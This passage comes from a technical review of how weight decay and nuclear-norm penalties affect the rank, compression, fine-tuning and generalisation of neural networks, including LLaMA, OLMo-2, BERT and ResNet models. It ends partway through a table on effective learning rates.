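Kobayashi and colleagues also looked for balanced factors in the seven-billion-weight LLaMA 2. In the first head of each layer, most rows of Q had nearly the same length as the matching rows of K, as balance requires. Across all heads, the weight-decay term was almost equal to the nuclear norm. They found the same in a published vision transformer.

Balanced factors can still have full rank, so this is not evidence that weight decay lowered the rank of these models. It is also only weak evidence that weight decay balanced the factors, because wide random matrices whose entries have the same variance start out nearly balanced, and gradient flow preserves that balance even without decay.

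Han, Bordt and colleagues measured ranks directly in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. In OLMo-2 models with about 1.5 billion weights, the usual weight decay of 0.1 left the attention products close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of KᵀQ but barely changed that of OV. In Llama-2 models, the rank of OV stayed nearly constant up to a decay of 1.0 and collapsed at higher values, where performance also dropped sharply. Both teams found that stronger decay lowers rank, but they disagree about whether the usual setting has much effect.

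### Cutting rank after training

When a model's rank is lowered only after training, the learning rate cannot explain any resulting change in performance. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, replaced individual weight matrices in trained models with their closest lower-rank approximations by hard thresholding the singular values. For each model and task, they chose the best feed-forward matrix and rank on a fifth of the data and tested them on the rest.

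GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, correctly answered 13.1 per cent of the factual questions in the CounterFact dataset. Keeping only one per cent of the rank of a feed-forward matrix in its last layer raised accuracy to 24.0 per cent. The seven-billion-weight LLaMA 2 improved from 35.6 to 37.6 per cent. Across three models and eight tasks, accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations.

Sharma and colleagues found that the gains from reducing rank came from feed-forward layers, mostly late ones. Reducing rank in early feed-forward layers tended to lower performance. In attention layers, they could remove much of the rank with little harm, but they also gained little. Kobayashi and colleagues later wrote that this result showed that reducing rank in attention layers mostly hurts performance, which is a stronger claim than Sharma and colleagues made.

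Sharma and colleagues interpret the cuts as removing noise. The largest gains were on facts that appear rarely in the training text. On questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after a cut, the original model had often produced a common word such as "the". When the researchers kept only the directions with small singular values, the model produced common words or incorrect answers of the right type.

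Two of their other results complicate this interpretation. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero, which does not target rank, improved GPT-J on CounterFact by a similar amount. Reducing rank also raised GPT-J's perplexity on the Pile from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0, making the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) propose that feed-forward layers learn which words commonly follow one another, while attention layers work out answers from the context. This would explain both the gains and the higher perplexity. After "Madrid is located in", the one-billion-weight Pythia model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. Reducing the rank of feed-forward matrices changed these to 0.027 and 0.300. "The" is a reasonable next word in ordinary text, so the reduction made the model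 better at answering the question but worse at imitating its training data. Without the reduction, the model also produced "Spain" when the prompt was "Madrid is located in the country of".

Chen and colleagues tested the explanation on a two-layer transformer that had to recall a symbol from its context. In half of the training examples, a fixed noise symbol replaced the right answer. The full model predicted the noise symbol about half the time, matching its training data. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the right answer a probability of about 0.98. They also proved that, in a simplified version, the feed-forward layer learns the noise symbol in the first training step from far fewer examples than the attention layer would need.

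On real reasoning problems, the benefit of a cut depended on the prompt. The next table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one to eight worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | One example | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 | 72.2 | 78.2 | 82.7 |
| Phi-3, lower rank | 66.1 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 50.0 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
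| Llama-3.1-8B, lower rank | 46.1 | 50.7 | 55.9 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 | 74.7 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lower rank | 73.6 | 75.6 | 77.7 | 77.0 |

Lower rank helped all three models when the prompt had one or two examples and hurt all three when it had four or eight. This pattern is easier to explain if the removed directions hold both unhelpful word associations and information that the model can use when it has a good prompt. If the penalty removed only noise, it should not become harmful when the prompt contains more information.

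### A task that needs full rank

Low rank can also make a function impossible to represent accurately. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) studies the task of finding the vector x in a set of unit vectors that is nearest to a given unit vector y. Since ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2xᵀy, the nearest vector is the one with the largest inner product with y. A single head can find it for any number of vectors if KᵀQ is a large multiple of the identity matrix and OV is the identity. All the singular values of the identity matrix are equal, so every direction matters equally for the task, and a nuclear-norm penalty would be large.

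A head of rank r reduces each vector to r numbers before it computes the scores. If the set contains only x₁ and x₂, the right answer depends on the sign of (x₁ − x₂)ᵀy, which involves all d directions of the space. Amsel and colleagues proved that adding heads is an extremely inefficient way to recover the missing information. To bring the average squared error below a constant divided by d + 1, the number of heads must exceed a constant times

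2^(d − (r + 1) log₂(2d/r)).

For d = 1,024 and r = 64, the bound is 2^699 times the constant. It is uninformative once r reaches about half of d. If a larger error is allowed, the required number of heads grows only as a power of d/r, but that power increases as the permitted error falls.

Adding a second, non-linear layer makes the task much easier for short sequences, because the number of low-rank heads then needs to grow only polynomially. For long sequences, Amsel and colleagues conjecture that full rank is necessary. In their experiments with standard multilayer transformers, full-rank models learned the task accurately and low-rank models performed poorly. Standard software divides a fixed total size among the heads, so using two heads instead of one halves the rank of each. This change alone made the results much worse. The version published in 2025, *Quality over Quantity in Attention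 Layers*, therefore warns that adding heads can severely reduce accuracy on some tasks.

The proof gives a case in which the true function requires high rank, which a low-rank penalty discourages. It does not show how often predicting text requires such a function. It also concerns a fixed limit on rank, whereas a model trained with a penalty can keep any direction that lowers the loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

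### Strong decay before fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model after pretraining, so the model with the lowest pretraining loss is not necessarily the most useful. Han and colleagues, in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different amounts of weight decay and fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. The table shows which amount gave the lowest validation loss after pretraining and which gave the best average results after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems.

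| Model | Training tokens per weight | Pretraining decay values | Best for validation loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | Ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | Ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 0, 0.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | Eleven, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

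The two goals conflict most clearly in the last row. With decay values of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, the validation loss was 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064 (perplexities of about 13.6, 13.7 and 15.0). Average accuracy on five general benchmarks before fine-tuning was 61, 60 and 56 per cent. After fine-tuning on the reasoning problems, however, both models with stronger decay did better than the one with a decay of 0.1.

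To check whether this result depended on their choice of settings, Han and colleagues varied the learning rate in pretraining, and the learning rate, batch size and weight decay in fine-tuning, for OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per weight. Models pretrained with stronger weight decay still performed better after fine-tuning. They tested only a few decay values in the two settings that needed the most compute, and they warn that the results may differ for larger models or much longer training.

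One conjecture is that lower-rank attention keeps a model from overfitting to noise in the pretraining text, which would make it easier to adapt. In the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the gap between validation and training loss narrowed steadily as weight decay increased. But between decay values of 0.6 and 1.0, validation loss rose while the gap continued to narrow, so the smaller gap did not mean better predictions of new text.

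The main experiments changed only weight decay, so they are good evidence that it improved fine-tuning, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that the link to rank is only a correlation. Stronger decay also helped a linear classifier identify a text's topic or sentiment from a model's internal representations. The classifier's accuracy closely tracked performance after fine-tuning, so better-organised representations could explain the benefit just as well as lower rank does.

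## Penalising the nuclear norm directly: noisy labels and language-model pretraining

In attention layers, weight decay indirectly penalises the nuclear norm, but only of products of two matrices. A direct penalty works on any weight matrix, including those in feed-forward layers. Andriianov and colleagues built such a penalty into the optimiser, as spectral weight decay. It raised test accuracy when the training set was small and many of its labels were wrong. In language models pretrained on fresh text, it lowered the rank of the weights but made predictions slightly worse.

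### How spectral weight decay works

At each training step, Adam first updates a weight matrix using the training loss alone, which gives a candidate Z = USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values. The method then subtracts ηλUVᵀ from Z, where η is the step size. The matrix UVᵀ, called the polar factor of Z, has the same singular directions as Z, but its non-zero singular values all equal 1. The subtraction therefore lowers every singular value of Z by ηλ.

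Ordinary weight decay instead multiplies every singular value by about 1 − ηλ. The table shows one step of each with ηλ = 0.01, along with exact soft-thresholding.

| Singular value of Z | Ordinary weight decay | Spectral weight decay | Soft-thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.004 | 0.00396 | 0.006, with the direction reversed | 0 |

Spectral weight decay removes 10% of a singular value of 0.1 but only about 0.33% of a singular value of 3. Singular values smaller than ηλ overshoot zero, so the method leaves very small values in place, whereas soft-thresholding would set them to zero.

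Computing the singular values of every weight matrix at every step would be slow. The Newton–Schulz iteration approximates the polar factor using only matrix multiplications. Its simplest form divides Z by its Frobenius norm to get X, then repeatedly replaces X with (3X − XXᵀX)/2. This leaves the singular directions unchanged and turns each singular value x into (3x − x³)/2, which is closer to 1. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Andriianov and colleagues used five steps of the faster polynomial that Muon uses. Very small singular values may not get close to 1 in five steps, so the amount subtracted is only roughly constant.

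In a test on a language model with 124 million weights, the approximation led to nearly the same effective rank as exact soft-thresholding and a lower final validation loss.

Factor decay also ends up subtracting a constant from each singular value, but in the one-direction example σ changes at the rate 2σ(s − σ − λ), which is slow when σ is small. Under plain gradient descent with a direct penalty on W, σ changes at the rate s − σ − λ, so a small singular value can shrink or recover quickly.

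### Training on wrong labels

Andriianov and colleagues replaced 10, 25, 40 or 60 per cent of the training labels with random ones and measured accuracy on test examples with correct labels. Even at 60 per cent, the right label is the most common one for each class. For handwritten digits, at least 40 per cent of the images of a given digit keep the right label, and each wrong label appears on at most about 7 per cent. A network can therefore still classify new images if it learns what the images of each digit have in common. If it memorises individual labels, it also learns the errors, which depend on which labels happened to change. This adds a lot of variance, in the sense of the first section, for regularisation to remove.

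For the digits, they trained a fully connected network with about 15 million weights and a recurrent network that read each image row by row, both on only 3,000 MNIST images for 60 passes. They also fine-tuned BERT-base for 25 passes on four text-classification datasets, updating only the last four of its 12 blocks and the layers after them. For BERT, they applied the penalty to the change from the pretrained weights, W − W₀, so it favoured low-rank changes, as LoRA does. They compared the nuclear-norm penalty with a squared Frobenius penalty on the same matrices.

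The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five random draws of the wrong labels.

| Data | 10% noise, no penalty | 10%, squared | 10%, spectral | 60% noise, no penalty | 60%, squared | 60%, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 88.0 | 86.9 | 88.0 | 45.7 | 45.8 | 63.6 |
| MNIST, recurrent | 91.3 | 91.1 | 94.1 | 51.7 | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| AG News | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 44.1 | 78.4 | 81.1 |
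| DBpedia | 98.0 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 73.7 | 96.7 | 97.9 |
| Yahoo Answers | 66.9 | 69.1 | 70.9 | 41.0 | 61.3 | 65.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 51.9 | 52.9 | 54.4 | 29.8 | 38.6 | 42.8 |

At 60 per cent label noise, spectral weight decay beat the squared penalty by up to 17.8 points on MNIST and 4.6 points on text. Its lead was smaller at 10 per cent noise in every comparison, as we would expect if spectral weight decay works by removing variance. On MNIST, the gains coincided with less memorisation of the wrong labels.

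In the BERT experiments, little of the benefit depended on the nuclear norm. On AG News with 60 per cent label noise, the squared penalty raised accuracy by 34 points and spectral weight decay added less than three more. Most of the improvement came from keeping the weights close to their pretrained values, which both penalties do.

On MNIST, the squared penalty barely helped at any noise level. This is surprising at 60 per cent noise, where shrinkage should help most. Andriianov and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength separately for each noise level, but if their search did not include strong enough values, the 17.8-point lead overstates the nuclear norm's advantage.

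Andriianov and colleagues also assumed that no clean validation data were available, so they always trained for a fixed length. Networks often learn the common pattern before they memorise individual errors. Someone with clean validation data could stop training at that point, which might remove much of the difference between the penalties. The researchers departed from their own assumption when they chose λ, because they tuned it for accuracy on clean validation data. For BERT, they tuned it only at 60 per cent noise and used the same value at the other levels.

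The reported results include no noise-free condition, so they do not show whether spectral weight decay helps when all the labels are correct. At 10 per cent noise, the fully connected network had the same mean accuracy and the same spread between runs with the penalty as without it, which suggests that the tuning had chosen a λ too small to matter. But the recurrent network gained almost three points at the same noise level, and 3,000 images are few enough to cause overfitting even when every label is correct.

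### Pretraining on fresh text

A penalty has much less to correct in pretraining. Andriianov and colleagues trained a LLaMA-type model with 257 million weights on 5.1 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a much larger collection of educational web pages. Raising λ from 0 to 0.7 lowered the mean effective rank of the weight matrices by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.10 per cent. If the loss without the penalty was about 3, perplexity rose by about 3.4 per cent. Larger values of λ lowered the rank and raised the loss even more.

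The bias-variance argument predicts this for a model that rarely sees the same text twice, since it has little opportunity to memorise. But the two sets of experiments also differ in their networks and tasks, so they don't show that the amount of data alone determined whether the penalty helped or hurt. Later experiments on ordinary weight decay vary the amount of data more directly.

The effect of lowering the rank on loss also depended on when the penalty started. Andriianov and colleagues took a 124-million-weight model pretrained with ordinary weight decay and fine-tuned it with spectral weight decay for 1,000 steps. Its effective rank fell by 15.9 per cent and its validation loss rose by 2.46 per cent, a much worse trade-off than in pretraining. A plausible reason is that a trained model already relies on many directions, whereas a model penalised from the start can learn to use fewer.

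The trade-off between rank and loss also depended on the optimiser. It was similar with Lion and Adam, but with Muon, lowering the rank raised the loss steeply. Muon's updates have roughly equal singular values, so they keep adding to directions that the penalty shrinks.

### Smaller models rather than better ones

The benefit in pretraining was that the models were easier to compress. Replacing a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix with two factors saves memory if their rank is below 640. It changes the model's predictions little if the discarded singular values are small, which the penalty encourages. Andriianov and colleagues found that they could cut each matrix to its effective rank with little damage, but reducing the rank further quickly made the model worse.

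When validation loss was allowed to rise by 4 per cent, the 500-million-weight model could be compressed 1.89-fold after spectral weight decay and 1.14-fold after ordinary weight decay. On a GPU, at a batch size of 256, the compressed models ran 1.18 and 1.01 times as fast as the full model, respectively. These savings in memory and time come at a fixed loss of quality, and they do not mean that the penalised model predicts new text better than an unpenalised model of the same size.

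In *SLORR*, González-Martínez and Liu (2026) found the same pattern with another penalty on weights, the Hoyer ratio, which is the squared nuclear norm divided by the squared Frobenius norm. The ratio is 1 for a matrix of rank 1, and its maximum is the matrix's rank, which it reaches when all the non-zero singular values are equal. For singular values of 3 and 1, it is 16/10 = 1.6. Doubling the matrix leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty targets the relative sizes of the singular values rather than the overall size of the weights.

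The next table gives their validation perplexities for a language model with 560 million weights, before compression and after truncating the matrices inside the transformer blocks with SVD-LLM. This method, which Andriianov and colleagues also used, takes account of the typical inputs to each layer.

| λ | Full model | 90% of block weights kept | 70% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.61 | 14.33 | 18.17 | 36.62 |
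| 0.000005 | 13.38 | 13.52 | 13.97 | 16.35 |
| 0.00001 | 13.76 | 13.93 | 14.37 | 15.93 |

The unpenalised model was the worst after compression, although it had been the best before. The best λ also rose with the amount of compression. Anyone who compares only the compressed models would conclude that the penalty improves predictions, but the full unpenalised model beats every other model in the table.

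González-Martínez and Liu also trained models with 135 million weights on four and eight times as much text. Truncating the matrices raised perplexity more the longer the models had trained, with or without the penalty. This fits the idea that a model can learn more directions in its weights from more data, though the experiment does not show which directions improved the predictions.

### Direct penalties in image classifiers

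Results for image classifiers are less consistent. González-Martínez and Liu trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet for 110 passes with several penalties, including the three in the table below, each at five to seven strengths. One of the three added the nuclear norm to the loss, so Adam rescaled its gradient, which does not happen in spectral weight decay. Another was factor decay on layers split into two full-size factors. The table gives percentage accuracy before any compression, which was 66.2% with ordinary weight decay alone.

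| Penalty | Weakest λ tried | Best λ | Strongest λ tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 66.6 | 67.9 | 56.2 |
| Factor decay | 67.1 | 67.9 | 60.8 |
| Hoyer ratio | 66.5 | 66.7 | 63.3 |

Penalising the nuclear norm raised accuracy by up to 1.7 points, then lowered it by ten points as the penalty was strengthened. Factor decay, an indirect nuclear-norm penalty, reached the same best accuracy. But more than half of its gain was present at the weakest decay, 0.0001, so part of the gain probably came from training two factors instead of one matrix.

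The Hoyer ratio favours low rank without favouring small weights, and penalising it improved accuracy by half a point at most. This suggests that the nuclear norm helped mainly by keeping the weights small, which raises the effective learning rate of layers that come before normalisation. González-Martínez and Liu note that the Hoyer ratio's gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so each step that reduces the ratio slightly increases their norm.

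The evidence for this explanation is limited to one run per setting, and the best λ was chosen by its accuracy on the same images used for the table's results. Standard training recipes also bring a ResNet-18 to about 70 per cent accuracy, so the baseline had room to improve for reasons unrelated to overfitting.

Training an already trained ResNet-50 for 30 more passes with the nuclear-norm penalty never improved accuracy, which fell steadily from 76.1 to 69.6 per cent as λ rose. But after compression to 54 per cent of the weights, a penalised network scored 72.9 per cent and the unpenalised one scored 40.3 per cent.

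*Q3R* (2025) presents another direct penalty, which steers weight matrices towards a rank chosen in advance. It is meant to train networks that lose little accuracy when truncated. In the ResNet-18 comparison, González-Martínez and Liu tried eleven settings of this penalty, and the best reached 66.5 per cent accuracy before compression, 0.3 points above the baseline.

### Penalties on features

Some researchers penalise the nuclear norm of a matrix other than the weights, such as the feature matrix, which holds the outputs of the network's last layer before the classifier for each example in a batch. If the feature matrix has low rank, the network represents the examples with few independent quantities. This can happen even when the weight matrices have full rank, because if a layer's inputs vary in only a few directions, so do its outputs before the activation function.

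*Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Shi, Ming and colleagues, 2023) uses this penalty when the test data come from a different source than the training data. For example, a classifier might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons, then have to recognise the same kinds of objects in sketches. Some features, such as an object's shape, predict the class in every source, while others, such as the background, predict it only in some. Shi and colleagues assume that these less reliable features are less strongly related to the class in the training data, so limiting the rank removes them first.

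An example with two features illustrates this. The first always has the same sign as the label. The second matches the label's sign 70 per cent of the time in training but only 30 per cent in testing. An unpenalised linear model used both features and scored 76 per cent on the test data, while the penalised model scored 94 per cent.

Shi and colleagues proved, for a simple linear model with many unreliable features, that weight decay can do much worse than random guessing on the shifted data. This holds even with unlimited training data, so variance is not the cause. Weight decay spreads the weight over every feature related to the label, and when the many weak features' correlations with the label reverse, their combined effect outweighs that of the reliable ones. A strict limit on the number of features used gives perfect accuracy if the limit is no higher than the number of reliable features.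 The same limit would keep the wrong features if the unreliable ones were the stronger predictors in training.

On five image datasets from the DomainBed benchmark, the penalty raised average accuracy on unseen sources from 63.3 to 65.0 per cent. The largest gain was 3.5 points on Terra Incognita, a set of wild-animal photographs from different camera locations. The unpenalised figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gap. When Shi and colleagues increased λ, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the rank of the features kept falling. They suggest that the penalty first removed unreliable features and later removed useful ones.

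### Penalties on the derivative

The Jacobian of a network at an input x is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. If it has low rank, small changes to x affect the output in only a few directions. For a linear network, the Jacobian is the weight matrix, so penalising one penalises the other. For nonlinear functions, the Jacobian and the feature matrix, which contains the outputs for several inputs, can have different ranks. The function that sends (x₁, x₂) to (cos x₁, sin x₁) has a Jacobian of rank 1 everywhere, because x₂ has no effect. Its outputs lie on a circle, so its feature matrix generally has rank 2.

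Computing the Jacobian is impractical for large inputs. For a network that removes noise from colour images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the Jacobian would take up nearly 40 terabytes. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, avoid this by extending the result behind factor decay to nonlinear functions. If a network first computes h and then g, its Jacobian is the product of the Jacobians of g and h, by the chain rule. Half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of those two Jacobians is therefore at least the nuclear norm of the network's Jacobian. They proved that penalising either quantity gives the same lowest achievable loss when g and h can be any smooth functions, though a network of fixed size may not reach that loss.

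The squared norms take little compute to estimate. When random noise of variance s² is added to the input of h, the squared change in its output averages about s² times the squared Frobenius norm of its Jacobian, for small s. The same works for g, so the penalty needs as few as two extra evaluations per example, one of h and one of g. On a problem with a known exact solution, the estimate led to about the same error as penalising the nuclear norm itself. Scarvelis and Solomon propose the method for learning to remove noise from images without clean examples. There, the low-rank assumption applies to small changes around each image, not to the network's weights.

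## Image classifiers and GPT-2: do small norms cause the benefit of weight decay?

Few developers penalise the nuclear norm directly. Most use ordinary weight decay, and the classical argument for it is that networks with smaller weights generalise better. Weight decay often lowers test error, but it changes the course of training as well as the final size of the weights. The small norms may therefore be a by-product of whatever causes the improvement.

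### Upper limits on the gap

Theorists support the classical view with generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on the generalisation gap that hold with high probability over the draw of the training set. Consider a network with L layers, trained on n examples whose inputs have length at most B. One norm-based bound, which Ledent and Alves quote from earlier work, is proportional to

B√(L/n) × P,

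where P is the product of the Frobenius norms of all the weight matrices. Their own bound rewards low rank instead. For a network whose layers all have width h and rank r, it is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

L√(rh/n).

Suppose a network has ten layers of width 1,000, its inputs have length 1, and each weight matrix has ten singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to zero. Every Frobenius norm is then √10. With n training examples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the norm-based bound is about 316,000/√n and the rank-based bound is 1,000/√n. Training and test error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the first bound is useful only above about 10¹¹ examples and the second only above a million. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so both bounds exceed 1 and neither limits the gap between training and test error.

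Multiplying every matrix by 0.9 lowers the norm-based bound by 65 per cent and leaves the rank-based bound unchanged. In a plain ReLU classifier, however, smaller margins cancel this reduction. The margin of an example is the score of the right class minus the highest other score. Classification bounds count a training example as fully correct only if its margin is at least some value γ, and the norm-based bound is inversely proportional to γ. Multiplying every matrix by 0.9 also shrinks every margin by 65 per cent, so γ must shrink by the same proportion for the same examples to count as correct, which returns the bound to its original value.

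Both bounds limit only the gap, and the chance of misclassifying a new example is at most the gap plus the share of training examples with a margin below γ. If all the weights are zero, both bounds are zero, but no training example reaches the margin. So a penalty can tighten a bound and still make predictions worse.

Ledent and Alves connect the two kinds of bound through the sum of σ^p over the singular values σ of a matrix, where p ranges from 0 (the rank) to 2 (the squared Frobenius norm). Their result holds for all these values of p at once, so one can choose the best p for each layer after training. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer. On BERT models of different sizes, the main factor in this bound grew more slowly with depth and width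 than the factor in an older norm-based bound. Sakai and Imaizumi did not compare either bound with measured generalisation gaps.

Most such proofs rely on uniform convergence, which means bounding the gap for every network in a set at once, such as all those with norms below a given size. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the usual method, which measures how well the networks in the set could fit random labels and then uses their norms to bound that ability. According to the paper, the resulting bounds are too large to be useful for networks with very many weights, and they sometimes rank networks in the wrong order.

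### Do norms predict the gap?

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this ranking on 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks covered every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. They stopped each run at about the same low training loss, so differences in the gap were mostly differences in test error. They computed more than 40 measures for each network and compared each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by gap.

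The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The theory behind norm-based bounds suggests positive values. Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training. Sharpness is high if small relative changes to the weights spoil the fit to the training data.

| Measure | Only weight decay varies | Only dropout varies | Only depth varies | All networks |
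|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.124 | −0.516 | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.669 | −0.833 | 0.526 | −0.263 |
| Bound based on largest singular values | −0.073 | −0.762 | −0.908 | −0.537 |
| Path norm | 0.338 | 0.270 | 0.934 | 0.373 |
| Sharpness | 0.741 | 0.148 | 0.824 | 0.484 |

Networks with a larger singular-value bound tended to have a smaller gap, the opposite of what the bound suggests. The Frobenius norm, which weight decay penalises, was almost unrelated to the gap. Of the norms, the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output, predicted the gap best.

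In the weight-decay column, Jiang and colleagues ranked networks by the strength of weight decay, expecting stronger decay to give a smaller generalisation gap, and the correlation was 0.735. Decay narrowed the gap fairly reliably, but the final norm was a poor predictor of how much it narrowed.

These correlations do not show what would happen if only the norm changed. More dropout usually narrows the generalisation gap, and in these networks it also raised the norms, so larger norms would go with smaller gaps even if they did not improve generalisation. Jiang and colleagues considered adding each measure to the loss as a penalty, but they pointed out that gradient descent is already biased towards some solutions, and that nobody can remove this bias to make a clean comparison.

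Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, raised a different objection, that norm-based bounds can grow with more data even as test error falls. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes, one example at a time, until 99 per cent of the examples had a margin of at least 10. With m training examples, the test error fell as m^−0.43, but the distance of the trained weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and two well-known norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the error by about 70 per cent and makes the bounds at least 6.6 times as large. The bounds behaved better when the networks were trained with larger batches.

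Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed cases in which no bound based on uniform convergence can work, even if it covers only the accurate classifiers that gradient descent finds. Here the classifier is simple almost everywhere but has tiny irregularities that depend on the training set. Each classifier does well on nearly all new data, but one can find a training set on which it does badly. They note that their results do not rule out useful bounds for networks trained with weight decay. Their objection therefore applies more strongly to using norms to explain why unpenalised networks generalise than to penalising norms.

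Later work has also cast doubt on the path norm. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With one optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added data. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and neither rose nor fell consistently. Dividing Adam's learning rate by ten raised it to between 100,000 and a million for small training sets, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error barely changed between the three set-ups.

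*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) obtains a more favourable result by measuring the path norm relative to the starting weights. For shallow networks trained on MNIST, this version was much smaller than the usual path norm and grew less with width, which gives a tighter bound. However, a tighter bound can still rank trained networks badly, and distance from the starting weights was one of the measures with a negative correlation in the 2019 comparison.

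### Equal norms, different test errors

A more direct test compares networks with the same norm and training loss. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes with a weight decay of 0.01 and starting learning rates of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.25. After 250 passes, they set the learning rate to 0.001 in every run. The runs ended with the same weight norm and training loss, and therefore the same penalised loss, but only those that had started with a large learning rate reached the lowest test error.

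So the norm and the fit together do not determine the test error, and minimising the penalised loss is not enough to get the full benefit of weight decay. D'Angelo and colleagues make the stronger claim that the norm of the trained weights is inconsequential. The experiment does not quite support this, because all three networks had small norms. It also does not rule out an effect of rank. The three networks could have had different ranks, since a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has the same Frobenius norm as one with singular values √10 and 0.

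Their explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering this loss by enlarging the weights, which makes the predictions more confident. With two classes, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin m has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. As the weights grow, the gradients nearly vanish, and so does the noise from computing each gradient on a random batch.

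Weight decay stops this growth. Combined with a large learning rate, it holds the training loss at a level where the noise persists. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the noise then acts as a separate penalty, ησ²‖J‖², where η is the learning rate, σ is the remaining size of the loss derivatives, and J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The Jacobian penalties described earlier use derivatives with respect to the inputs instead. If so, training would settle around a solution whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

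To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with many combinations of η and the decay strength λ. They measured a running average of the weights, which removes most of the noise. Combinations with the same product ηλ had similar test errors. As the product rose, the norm of J fell steadily. The test error fell and then rose again, as expected if the penalty eventually becomes too strong. The training loss also levelled off in a VGG network without normalisation layers, so this part of the mechanism does not depend on normalisation.

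However, when they reduced the noise by lowering the learning rate at the end of training instead of averaging the weights, larger starting learning rates led to a larger norm of J. They suggest that lowering the learning rate changes the noise and therefore the solution, but the result still casts doubt on whether the norm of J explains the lower test error.

### How decay raises the effective learning rate

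When a normalisation layer follows a weight matrix W, we can calculate exactly how weight decay changes training. Let L(W) be the training loss, and suppose that L(cW) = L(W) for every positive c. Scaling W up then leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient G(W) is perpendicular to W. Differentiating L(cW) = L(W) with respect to W gives cG(cW) = G(W), so doubling the weights halves the gradient.

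Write W = RU, where R is the Frobenius norm of W and U is a matrix of norm 1 with the same direction. Since G(W) = G(U)/R, one step of gradient descent gives

W − ηG(W) = R[U − (η/R²)G(U)].

The direction of the weights changes exactly as it would if their norm were 1 and the step size were η/R², which is called the effective learning rate. Adam's steps hardly depend on the length of the gradient, so larger weights slow the change in direction by a factor of R rather than R², and the effective learning rate is η/R.

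Because the gradient is perpendicular to W, each step adds η²g²/R² to R² by Pythagoras' theorem, where g is the norm of G(U). Without decay, the weights can therefore only grow and the effective learning rate can only fall. Weight decay removes about 2ηλR² from R² at each step. The two changes balance when R⁴ = ηg²/(2λ). The effective learning rate is then √(2ηλ)/g, so quadrupling the decay doubles the rate. This rate depends on the product ηλ, which also determined the test error in the Tiny-ImageNet runs.

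The next table applies these equations to η = 0.1, a starting norm of 1 and a constant g of 1.

| Steps | R², no decay | Effective rate, no decay | R², λ = 0.0005 | Effective rate, λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
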